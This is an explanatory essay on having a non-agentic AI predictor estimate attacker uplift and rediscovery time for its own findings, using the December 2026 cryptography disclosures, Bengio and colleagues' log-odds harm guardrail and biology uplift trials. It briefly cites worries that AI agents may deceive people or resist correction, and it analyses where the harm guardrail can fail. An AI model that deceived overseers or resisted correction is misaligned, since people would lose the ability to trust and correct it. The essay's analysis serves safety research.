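# Using a scientific AI predictor to forecast the uplift and rediscovery time of its own findings

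## What a scientific predictor is, and the decision its findings force

An AI system that does research can find things that attackers could use, such as a flaw in common software or a weakness in a cipher. Before anyone publishes such a finding, someone has to judge how much it would help an attacker and how long other people would take to reach it on their own. One proposal is to have the system that made the discovery answer both questions with probabilities. The proposal draws on computer security, forecasting research, and a design for AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals.

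A case from December 2026 illustrates most of the problem. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, the companies behind the Claude and GPT models, announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles information so that only the holder of a key can read it. Online banking, private messages and hospital records depend on it, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), and much of it rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The companies said the weaknesses are in that mathematics, where they "have always existed". The remedy is to move to different algorithms, because a software patch can't fix weaknesses that didn't come from programming mistakes.

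In recent months, researchers at each company made their discovery separately while testing unreleased models. Neither company described its discovery, and outsiders cannot tell whether the two found one weakness or several.

Both companies went to the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, before either had spoken publicly, the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, joined two other agencies in announcing that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies had consulted the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of the matter from its American partners through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer,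 Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but declined to name the algorithms.

So did everyone else in an official position. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. But they said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms that the US standards body NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. They also moved up their own switch to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, noted the largest gap in the public account: nobody outside knows whether the weaknesses partly undermine the assumptions behind the affected standards or break them completely.

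Without public details, people relied on rumour. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) described security experts piecing the story together from the remarks of an executive whose company had been briefed and from the list of algorithms that the NSA flagged in its guidance. The people who knew the details were, as Soghoian understood it, sworn to secrecy. Cryptocurrencies plunged the same week, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

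### The decision and its two quantities

Someone with a finding of this kind can publish it, tell only the people who can defend against it, or keep it secret. In practice these options overlap, and Anthropic alone made three different choices within half a year. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) publicly describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with a Claude model. One weakens HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and the other applies to a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production.

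In November the company was more careful with a set of results on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the post-quantum standards. It showed them to the government and, on 16 November, to outside cryptographers, then published them two weeks later. In December it told the government and kept the substance from everyone else.

Two quantities explain most of the difference between these choices. *Uplift* is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or the time and money saved, that comes from having the finding. It is measured against what attackers can already do, so an important result can have an uplift of nearly zero. The lattice results had an uplift close to zero. Their main item was a new attack for quantum computers, which mattered for theory because it showed that security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed if designers scaled the standards up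 in a certain way. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by the outside cryptographers who had seen the results early, estimates that against the standards at their present sizes, the new attack needs far more computation than the best older ones, which are themselves far out of reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to carry it out against the smallest versions. Someone who read the results on the day of publication therefore gained nothing usable. The group expected improvements to the attack in the near future, so its estimate applies to the time it was made and will need revising.

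The uplift from the December weaknesses could be large, and some of it could apply to messages already sent. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. New algorithms protect future messages but not those an adversary has stored.

*Rediscovery time* is the time until someone else reaches the same finding independently, and it limits how long secrecy is useful. If rivals would need ten years, a lab can withhold a weakness while defenders replace the affected algorithm at a sensible pace. If rivals would need three months, the replacement will come too late, and secrecy will have kept ordinary users from preparing. Replacement is slow. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum algorithms, with deadlines of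 2030 and 2031 for the most valuable systems. The two companies reached their findings separately within months of each other, which is some evidence that rediscovery time is short, and they themselves wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

When uplift is low, publication does little harm and lets other researchers check and extend the work. When uplift is high and rediscovery is far off, the case for telling defenders quietly is strong. The choice is hard when uplift is high and rediscovery will come early, because silence then protects people only briefly, while publication helps every attacker at once. Public warnings can also do harm. Soghoian feared a panicked upgrade without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, with important systems failing in the process.

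In December, nobody put a number on the uplift or the rediscovery time. The companies and the agencies said only that the threat was not "immediate", which could mean a rediscovery time of four months or four years. The companies' own deadline of mid-2027 is more informative because it implies they thought several years would be too long to wait. A defender setting a budget and a date would want that judgement as a probability.

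### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system designed to output probabilities. They worried that AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals, might come to deceive people or resist correction while pursuing those goals. They argued that dangerous agency needs intelligence, some power to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals and almost no power to act, because it can only return estimates.

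The design has two components. A *world model* takes in observations and generates theories that might explain them, giving more weight to the theories that the evidence supports. An *inference machine* then takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability that Y is true. In its ideal form it averages over the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Here D is the evidence, T is a theory, and the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose the question is whether another laboratory will find a given weakness within a year. Under some theories, the key idea is close to published work and several groups are near it, while under others the discovery took an odd route that few would try. The system would work out the chance of rediscovery under each theory, weight it by the theory's credibility, and add the results. There is one correct result for any question and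 body of evidence, so a system that computed it exactly could not adjust its answer to influence the person asking. Real systems only approximate the result, and Bengio and colleagues treat the resulting errors as a central part of their research plan.

A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), states the training conditions more precisely. The effects of an answer in the world must never feed back into training as a reward. The paper calls the resulting system honest in the narrow sense that its probabilities are calibrated and serve no strategy. An honest predictor can still be wrong when data or computing power is scarce. Ordinary program code around the predictor does any goal-directed work a task needs, and people can inspect that code. It includes a guardrail that blocks an answer when the predicted harm of releasing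 it is too high.

A predictor without goals can still contribute to discoveries, because the surrounding code does the searching by putting one question after another to it. Another component proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Such a search could produce an attack on a cipher. The predictor's honesty would make the attack more credible but no less dangerous, and neither paper by Bengio and colleagues claims otherwise. The 2025 paper leaves misuse by people to other safeguards, and the 2026 paper puts it outside the scope of its safety argument.

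Present-day language models are trained differently. They first learn to continue text that people wrote, and then to give answers that human raters or automatic graders reward. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, illustrate the contrast with a company that declares its product safe. In a Scientist AI's training data, the declaration would be evidence that the company made it, and the product's safety would remain an open question with a probability attached. Language model training does not distinguish in this way between a claim being made and being true. If someone asks a language model how dangerous a finding is, the answer may resemble what people usually write about dangerous findings, or what raters have rewarded before. It may also be a good estimate, but only measurement can show whether it is.

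Nearly all the measurements so far concern language models, because the full Scientist AI does not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but they do not give a finished algorithm. Their nearer-term plan, in the 2025 paper, is to adapt an existing frontier model into a guardrail. The December findings also came from tests of the companies' own unreleased models. The forecasting record of language models is therefore indirect evidence about a predictor without goals. It should carry over best where the difficulty lies in the question itself, such as a lack of past cases to learn from, and least where the difficulty comes from how language models learn.

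### Why ask the finder

The model that produced a finding is an obvious candidate to assess it, since a system that can construct an attack can usually also calculate what the attack would cost to run. Experts already use models for this. In a footnote to its assessment of the lattice results, CIRG disclosed that its members had used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost. But human cryptographers chose the question and took responsibility for the answer, and cost is the most mathematical part of uplift. How many attackers could afford the attack, and what they would do with the result, are less mathematical questions.

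The model that made the finding is also available as soon as the discovery is made, when the decision is most urgent and nobody else has read the work. Asking it for a forecast tells no one else about the finding, and the forecast can stay inside the laboratory. When outsiders are briefed, hints can leak quickly, as happened in December. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, was among the companies briefed. According to Soghoian, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, then advised the public to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two systems that web encryption mainly relies on, were affected.

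The argument that may matter most in the long run is that few people can review the findings. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that some findings are much easier to check than others. For a complete attack like the one on HAWK, the finder can hand over code that anyone can run for a few hours to see whether it recovers the keys. For a subtler speed-up like the AES result, a machine-checked proof helps, but someone must still check that the theorem's exact wording states the right claim, which often takes a human expert. Few people can do this, and judging how dangerous a finding is also falls largely to them. If models keep producing findings at the pace of 2026, many will wait for review, and someone else could rediscover a finding while it waits.

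These arguments show that the finder could make its estimate early, with little effort and without revealing the finding to others. They give only partial support for the estimate's accuracy, and less for rediscovery time than for uplift, because rediscovery time depends on other groups' work that the finder cannot see. The probabilities may be poorly calibrated, especially for rare events with few precedents. The finder would also be judging its own work, so a mistake in the finding could carry over unnoticed into the estimate of its danger.

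*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose predictor A gives each of 100 findings a 20% chance that someone else will reach it within a year. If others reach about 20 of them in that time, A was well calibrated. If they reach 45, A badly underestimated the chance of rediscovery, and a laboratory that followed A's advice to stay silent left defenders exposed more than twice as often as it expected. A single case could not have revealed the error, since one early rediscovery is quite possible at 20%.

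A calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. Suppose predictor B assesses the same 100 findings and gives 20 of them an 80% chance of rediscovery and the other 80 a 5% chance. Others then rediscover 16 findings from the first group and 4 from the second. A and B were both calibrated and both correctly predicted 20 rediscoveries in total, but only B's forecasts would have helped the laboratory decide which findings to take to defenders first.

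## How the harm question is put to the predictor

"How dangerous is this finding?" has no yes-or-no answer, so a predictor can't attach a probability to it as it can to whether others will reach the finding within a year. Someone first has to name an event that will either happen or not, and then ask how much likelier it becomes if the finding is released. Bengio and colleagues set out one way to do this in their 2026 paper. Their rule covers a smaller decision than disclosure, whether a system should answer a single question from a user. But it quantifies the danger that release adds, and a laboratory could build much of what it needs to decide on disclosure from it.

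### The rule step by step

The choice of harmful event, which the paper calls H, is a value judgement that Bengio and colleagues leave to the system's designers, who can write H in ordinary language. Their examples include an AI system reducing people's ability to shut it down, and severe mental-health harm to a given number of previously healthy users. The wording need not be perfect. If H has several plausible readings, the predictor should take all of them into account, so that a hazardous reading raises the estimate of harm.

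A user then asks how likely a statement is to be true, and the predictor estimates a probability, q. Before returning q, the surrounding program asks the same predictor two more questions: how likely H is if the user receives q, and how likely H is if the user receives nothing. The program compares the two answers in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p, or logit p, is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale, a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 is about as large as a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

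The paper's formula for the comparison is:

Δrel_Q(c, x, y, q) = logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y|x) = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y|x) = noprediction))

- y is the statement the user asks about, and x is the background that comes with the question.
- Q is the predictor, and Q(H | …) is its probability for H under the conditions after the bar.
- q is the answer the system is thinking of releasing, adjusted as far as possible to stay accurate once people have seen it.
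- Q̃(y|x) is the reply the system actually gives, which is either a number or the symbol *noprediction*.
- c is the context at that moment. It usually includes x and may include earlier questions and answers.
- do(…) means that the reply takes the stated value by intervention, while the system's way of answering every other question stays the same.

The rule itself is then short:

γ_Q(y|x) = noprediction if Δrel_Q(c, x, y, q) ≥ α, and q otherwise

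Here γ_Q is the predictor with its guardrail, and α is a threshold of zero or higher that people choose. Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative value, to allow for errors in the estimates.

*The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account by LawZero, the research organisation behind the design, gives an example in which a user asks whether a certain series of steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this answer would lead to an event the designers have marked as harmful, and the system returns *noprediction*. LawZero doesn't give the chance of harm without the answer, but if it were 1%, answering would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.75. Even a probability alone can be worth withholding, because the user can judge from it whether a recipe is worth trying.

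The do() notation marks an interventional forecast, which estimates what would happen if a given action were taken, regardless of the laboratory's reasons for taking it. Laboratories mostly publish findings they have already judged harmless, so harm seldom follows publication. A predictor that relied on this correlation would underestimate the danger of publishing a finding that nobody had vetted. In the paper, an intervention on the reply can change the predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past. The predictor has to learn to answer interventional questions during training, and Bengio and colleagues suggest including toy cases in which a prediction visibly affects what happens next.

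### Small probabilities and large harms

Suppose a laboratory has two findings and sets α at 1.5. One is a flaw in a restaurant-booking app, where H is the theft of customer records, and publication would raise the chance of H from 1% to 3%. The other is a weakness in the software that controls a power grid, where H is a nationwide blackout, and publication would raise the chance of H from 0.001% to 0.01%.

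For the app, logit 0.03 − logit 0.01 = 1.12, so the rule releases the finding. For the grid, the difference is 2.30, so the rule withholds the finding. Yet publishing the app's flaw raises the probability by two percentage points, while publishing the grid's weakness raises it by 0.009 percentage points, over 200 times less.

The verdicts look right only because a blackout is so much worse than a theft of booking records. If the theft would cost $10 million, publishing the booking flaw adds $200,000 in expected loss. Publishing the grid weakness raises the chance of a blackout by less, so it adds more expected loss only if the blackout would cost more than about $2.2 billion, which it probably would. If the numbers were swapped, so that publication raised the chance of the blackout from 1% to 3% and the chance of the theft from 0.001% to 0.01%, the rule would publish the grid weakness and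 suppress the booking flaw, because H is either true or false and nothing in the formula measures how bad the harm would be.

A laboratory that uses this rule therefore needs a separate event and a separate threshold for each size of harm, with a lower α for worse events. A threshold of 1.5 also means something different at different starting points. It allows any release that multiplies the odds of H by less than about 4.5, and in percentage points that permits very little at one end and a great deal in the middle:

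| Chance of H if the system withholds | Chance of H at which the rule starts to withhold | Rise it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0045% | 0.0035 points |
| 1% | 4.3% | 3.3 points |
| 20% | 53% | 33 points |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points |

Log-odds approach minus infinity as a probability approaches zero, so the paper replaces any probability below a small floor, ε, with ε itself. The rule therefore ignores any increase in risk that stays below ε, and the paper does not give a value for ε. If ε were 0.01%, both probabilities for the blackout would become 0.01%, the difference would be zero, and the rule would publish the grid weakness. At α = 1.5, the rule would withhold it only if ε were below about 0.002%.

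Earlier versions of the guardrail limited the absolute risk of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail meant to reject an action when its probability of harm might be too high, and the 2025 Scientist AI proposal from Bengio and colleagues kept a threshold on the estimated risk itself. With a cap of 2%, this test would block the booking flaw and allow publication of the grid weakness. If the background risk were already 5%, it would block every release, including those that add no risk. Measuring the rise over a baseline fixes that problem but creates the one in the table. A laboratory could reasonably run both tests and closely examine any finding on which they disagree.

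Another idea in the 2024 paper that bears on disclosure is to use a pessimistic estimate of harm instead of the average. Suppose the evidence leaves two theories about a finding. Under the first, which has 90% credibility, only a few specialists could turn the finding into an attack, and the chance of harm is 1%. Under the second, which has 10% credibility, anyone with a good AI model could do so, and the chance is 40%. The average is 4.9%. Bengio and colleagues would instead use the figure from the theory with the largest product of credibility and harm. Here that is the second theory (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, against 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009), so the estimate is 40%. They prove that with enough independent data this estimate is at least as high as the harm probability under the true theory, provided the true theory is among those considered. Nobody has enough data on new findings to rely on the proof.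 Still, the gap between 4.9% and 40% is worth reporting, because it would show the people deciding that most of the risk depends on one doubtful question.

### When silence is not the cautious choice

The rule compares release with silence, and Bengio and colleagues state that this assumes silence is the conservative option and that nothing happens by default. They add that the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risk. The assumption is usually fair for a question about toxins, because if the system says nothing, the user is roughly where they were before.

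For a finding that others will soon reach, it fails, because silence then buys little time and keeps defenders from preparing.

The formula does take some account of this. An accurate estimate of H under silence already includes the chance that someone else makes the discovery and uses it. What goes wrong is easier to see with numbers. Take a weakness in widely used software, let H be a major attack through it within a year, and suppose the predictor gives these estimates:

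| Action | Chance that an attacker has the weakness | Chance that the attack then succeeds | Chance of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Say nothing | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Tell the defenders privately | 50% | 10% | 5% |

Publishing the weakness reveals it to every attacker but also prompts defenders to repair their systems quickly. If the weakness is kept secret, there is a 50% chance that an attacker finds it anyway, in which case defenders will be unprepared. Warning defenders privately does not prevent rediscovery, but it lets them repair most systems in time.

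The guardrail compares a 25% probability of harm from publication with 20% from silence. The difference is 0.29 in log-odds, below the threshold of 1.5, so the rule allows publication, the worst of the three actions. If the laboratory uses the private warning as the baseline instead, the differences are 1.85 for publication and 1.56 for silence, and the rule rejects both. The verdict depends on the baseline, and silence is a poor one here. Bengio and colleagues come close to this point when they note that a guardrail on actions needs a conservative default action. For findings of this kind, that default would often be to tell the people who can repair the damage.

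The same assumption affects what happens when the predictor is unsure. The 2026 paper recommends abstaining when uncertainty is large, which does little harm when a chatbot is answering a question. But forecasts about new findings will often be uncertain, so a laboratory that followed this recommendation would stay silent about the findings it understood least until it understood them.

### Questions precise enough to answer

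A laboratory also has more options than release and silence. Lu and Bengio describe how, when an AI agent proposes a consequential action, the controlling software can permit it, add restrictions, ask for a different plan, pass the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. A laboratory can similarly publish the whole method, announce that a weakness exists without describing it, brief a government, warn the maker of the software, or wait until a fixed date and decide again. Each option is a separate action to put inside do(…) and needs its own estimate.

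Lu and Bengio also split the harm question into several questions. In their example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor gives separate probabilities that the patch will repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. A single question about whether the patch is safe would have combined these outcomes.

The predictor needs statements that are definitely true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies in the 2026 paper, and "Red is the best color" does not, though "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" does. "This finding is dangerous" is closer to the remark about red, because its truth depends on who is speaking and what they fear. Suppose the finding is a flaw in a file-transfer program that many hospitals use. The vague worry becomes a usable question once someone fills in five details:

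| Detail | Too vague | Precise enough |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | "hackers" | a criminal group with no specialist of its own |
| Target | "the health sector" | hospitals in the European Union that run the program |
| Effect | "serious harm" | theft of patient records from at least ten of them |
| Date | "soon" | by 30 June 2027 |
| Action | "if this gets out" | if the laboratory publishes the full method on 15 January 2027 |

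The laboratory asks the predictor, *"If the laboratory takes this action on this date, will this attacker cause this effect to this target by this end date?"* It then repeats the question, changing one detail at a time. With two kinds of attacker, three actions and two end dates, this gives twelve forecasts for a single target.

The end date affects how much the probabilities differ between actions. Over fifty years, somebody will almost certainly find and use the flaw whatever the laboratory does, so the probabilities are nearly the same for every action and the comparison shows almost nothing. Over six months, the probabilities may differ a great deal.

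The forecast uplift also depends on whether the question counts thefts by any route or only those through the published flaw. If thieves already have a 30% chance of robbing ten hospitals by other means, and publication raises the total to 35%, the rise is only 0.23 in log-odds. If the question counts only thefts through this flaw, publication might raise the chance from 0.5% to 5%, a rise of 2.35. The narrow wording exaggerates the harm if the thieves would otherwise have broken in some other way, while the broad wording can make a real increase look small because many thefts would happen anyway. A laboratory should ask both versions and treat a large gap between them as a sign that attackers may be switching methods.

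Three further questions explain why the harm estimates differ from one action to another:

- If the laboratory says nothing, will anyone outside it find the flaw by 30 June 2027?
- If it warns the maker of the program, will the details leak before a repair is ready?
- If it warns the maker, will at least four in five of the affected hospitals have installed the repair by that date?

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking about more extreme hypotheticals, such as a world where the AI's output has no influence at all, for instance because someone deletes it at once. This is a good way to ask about rediscovery because it removes any hint the laboratory might give. But they also warn that a hypothetical which contradicts the evidence has no single right answer. A conditional probability divides by the probability of its premise, and when that probability is zero, any answer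 is as valid as any other. For example, after the joint announcement of December 2026, asking how soon others would find the cryptographic weaknesses "if nobody had announced them" contradicts the public record. Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail refuse such questions, along with those whose premise is extremely unlikely. In practice, the laboratory should ask only about actions it can still take.

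Findings also come out piecemeal. A laboratory might publish a theorem in March, a cost estimate in May and some test code in July, and the guardrail could approve each of them. Suppose each adds 1.4 to the log-odds of harm, just below the threshold, on top of the increase from earlier releases. Together they add 4.2, which raises the probability of a harm from 0.01% to about 0.66%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable total. They define a second threshold for the whole series and suggest dividing it as a budget among individual releases, but leave the details to later work. A laboratory would therefore need to keep a record of what it has already disclosed and include it in the context c each time it queries the predictor.

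### What the guarantee leaves out

The 2026 paper is mainly a safety argument. Its central theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor whose errors are coordinated in a way that lets a serious harm through. This guarantee for the guardrail does not cover ordinary mistakes or the misuse of honest answers.

A laboratory with a dangerous finding fears misuse by attackers most. The guardrail is partly meant to prevent such misuse, as the toxin example shows, but how well it does so depends on the accuracy of its estimates, which the theorem does not guarantee.

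Honest mistakes may be the larger gap. Suppose the predictor has learned little about how criminal groups buy and share tools, and estimates that publishing the hospital flaw would raise the chance of harm from 0.5% to 1%. That is a rise of 0.70 in log-odds, so the rule allows publication. Someone who knew those groups well would have estimated 5%, a rise of 2.35, and the rule would have blocked publication. Bengio and colleagues measure safety against the probabilities that ideal reasoning would draw from the available data. They treat whether those data are sufficient to recognise a hazard as a separate question.

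They also acknowledge that a predictor may be overconfident on rare questions even if it does well in general, and they compare this to established theories failing when experiments reach untested conditions. New findings tend to raise such rare questions. There is little room for error at small probabilities, because underestimating one by a factor of two lowers its log-odds by about 0.7, nearly half of a threshold of 1.5.

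## Forecasting uplift: how much a finding would help an attacker

The harm from publishing a finding depends on who would read it, what it would add to their abilities, and how quickly defenders would react. Uplift covers only what it would add to an attacker's abilities. For an attacker of type a, it is the difference between two forecasts:

U(a) = P(success | a, do(a has the finding)) − P(success | a, do(a lacks the finding))

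The forecasts with and without the finding must assume the same attacker, target and end date, and the same knowledge among defenders. Publication often prompts defenders to repair their systems. If only the forecast with the finding includes those repairs, the difference between the two forecasts will understate how much the finding would help an attacker who obtains it without the defenders knowing.

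The do() is needed because groups that hold rare, unpublished flaws tend to be skilled and well funded, and would often succeed without those flaws. Comparing these groups with groups that hold none would therefore overstate how much the flaws help.

Attackers can also use other flaws, stolen passwords and freely available AI models, so the uplift from the same finding falls as these alternatives improve. A finding that only saves time, say five months of work, raises the chance of success much more when the end date is two months away than when it is a year away.

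### The step that holds an attacker back

An attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every step, so the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates AI's effect on cyberattacks this way, using experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. The table below applies the method to the flaw in the hospitals' file-transfer program. All the numbers are invented, and the flaw changes only the chance of success at the second step, getting through the program.

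| Attacker | Reach the program | Get through it | Reach the records unnoticed | Copy them out | Success without the flaw | Success with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group with no specialist | 90% | 10% → 70% | 50% | 80% | 3.6% | 25% |
| State intelligence service | 95% | 90% → 95% | 90% | 95% | 73% | 77% |
| Lone amateur | 50% | 1% → 40% | 5% | 40% | 0.01% | 0.4% |

The criminal group gains about 22 percentage points, because getting through the program was its main obstacle and it could manage the rest. The intelligence service gains four points, because it already had other ways in. The amateur's chance rises fortyfold but is still tiny, because an amateur who gets in rarely reaches the records unnoticed. That gain is the largest of the three in log-odds and the smallest in percentage points. For a laboratory, the number of attackers of each type matters as much as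 either measure. If 20 criminal groups and 1,000 amateurs each tried once, the flaw would add about four thefts by the groups and four by the amateurs.

Suppose the laboratory has found a quick way to tell which hospitals run the program. That raises the criminal group's chance of completing the first step from 90% to 100%, and its overall chance of success from 3.6% to 4.0%. Making a step certain can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p, where p is the step's original probability. The limit is a factor of 1.1 for a step that works 90% of the time and 10 for one that works 10% of the time. Removing a large obstacle may also help little if another remains. If the group had only a 2% chance of reaching the records unnoticed, the original flaw would still multiply its overall chance by seven, but only from 0.14% to 1.0%.

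When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, each later probability applies only to the attackers who passed the earlier steps, so a finding that helps with an early step can change the later probabilities too. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. Among groups that pass the first step, nine in ten are skilled, so 82% pass the second, and overall success is 0.5 × 0.82 = 41%. Now suppose a finding gets every group past the first step. A forecaster who changes only the first probability predicts 82% success, an uplift of 41 points. But the unskilled groups now reach the second step as well, so only 50% of groups pass it, and the true uplift is 9 points. A predictor should therefore re-estimate the later steps for the case where attackers have the finding.

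*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also makes separate forecasts for attackers using the best AI available at the time and attackers using AI that reaches the top of every capability measure in the model. Because published attacks tend to improve, a laboratory could similarly make one forecast for a finding as it stands and another for what specialists might turn it into within a year.

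To forecast uplift, someone has to know which step of an attack is the obstacle. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, looked for the obstacles using detailed timelines of real break-ins and expert estimates of the relative resources each phase of past attacks required. They proposed measuring an AI model by how far it reduces the resources needed for the most demanding stages, based on the time a task takes, the success rate, the expertise a user still needs, and how easily the model can repeat the task against many targets. The same four measures would suit a finding. They also name the search for new flaws as one of the stages that used to limit complex attacks to well-resourced groups. A forecaster would have to check whether that search is still an obstacle now that AI models find flaws in large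 numbers.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a similar model for biological risk that includes the number of potential attackers. It covers individuals or very small groups who might start an epidemic, and sorts the population into biologists with doctorates, science graduates and everyone else. For each type, it estimates how many could make a virus, how many would escape detection and how many would try. Righetti then supposed that AI coaching let a further 10% of science graduates do the laboratory work and also helped attackers plan. The number of capable people rose elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of such an epidemic rose about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance rose less because the model gives the newly capable people a lower probability of trying than the trained biologists. The 90% ranges are wide,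 at 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after. Eleven reviewers' median estimates were 0.1% before and 0.6% after.

### What a randomised trial measured

These step probabilities are judgements, and few experiments test them. The largest public one in a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a stocked laboratory and a list of goals but no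 instructions. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome in advance as completion of three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus). Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both a fall of three quarters and a rise to about two and a half times the rate without AI, so the result does not establish that the help was useless. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

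In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI produced a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 stages that the trial tracked. These results fit a modest benefit better than no benefit, and the upper limit of the interval makes a very large benefit unlikely for novices using the models of that time.

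The results for individual tasks fit a model in which the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of finishing each step. AI helped most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Assembling the DNA and producing the virus were harder. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and the people using them requested the right materials no more often than the others did. If AI had improved only the cell task, by a quarter, completion of all three would have gone from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one extra person out of 77. The trial was too small to detect a difference of that size. The calculation is rough, because participants chose which tasks to attempt and some tasks opened only after others.

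Hong and colleagues measured how much a model helps a person, which differs from the uplift of a finding. A model gives advice on every step for weeks, and its value depends on whether the user asks good questions. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. A finding is one specific piece of knowledge, which may remove an obstacle completely or not help a novice at all. So the figure of 1.42 can't be used as an estimate of the uplift of any particular finding, but a similar experiment could measure it. A laboratory could tell a few trusted people about an older, already repaired flaw of a similar kind, withhold it from others with the same training, and count how many in each group complete a harmless version of the task.

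Uplift also depends on the kind of work. In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87) on biology problems solved at a computer. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that had an expert comparison, and the models working alone often did better still. Attacks on software also take place at a computer, which is some reason to expect larger uplift there than in Hong and colleagues' laboratory, although answering a set question correctly requires much less than carrying an attack through every step.

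### Expert forecasts set against the result

Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The group included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other questions. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table's last column divides the second median by the first.

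| | Complete the core tasks, internet only | Complete the core tasks, with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters clearly overestimated what novices with AI could do. A rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes among 77 people, but only four succeeded. Superforecasters came closest to the observed rates and virologists were furthest off, though the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain.

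For uplift, however, the ratio between the two columns matters more than either column. The forecasters' ratio of 2.3 lies inside the trial's interval, so the trial does not rule it out. The virologists did worst on the rates, but their ratio was closest to the pooled analysis's estimate of 1.32 for the three core tasks. That may well be luck, but a forecaster can be badly wrong about how hard a task is and still be roughly right about how much a tool would help, so a laboratory needs to score a predictor on both.

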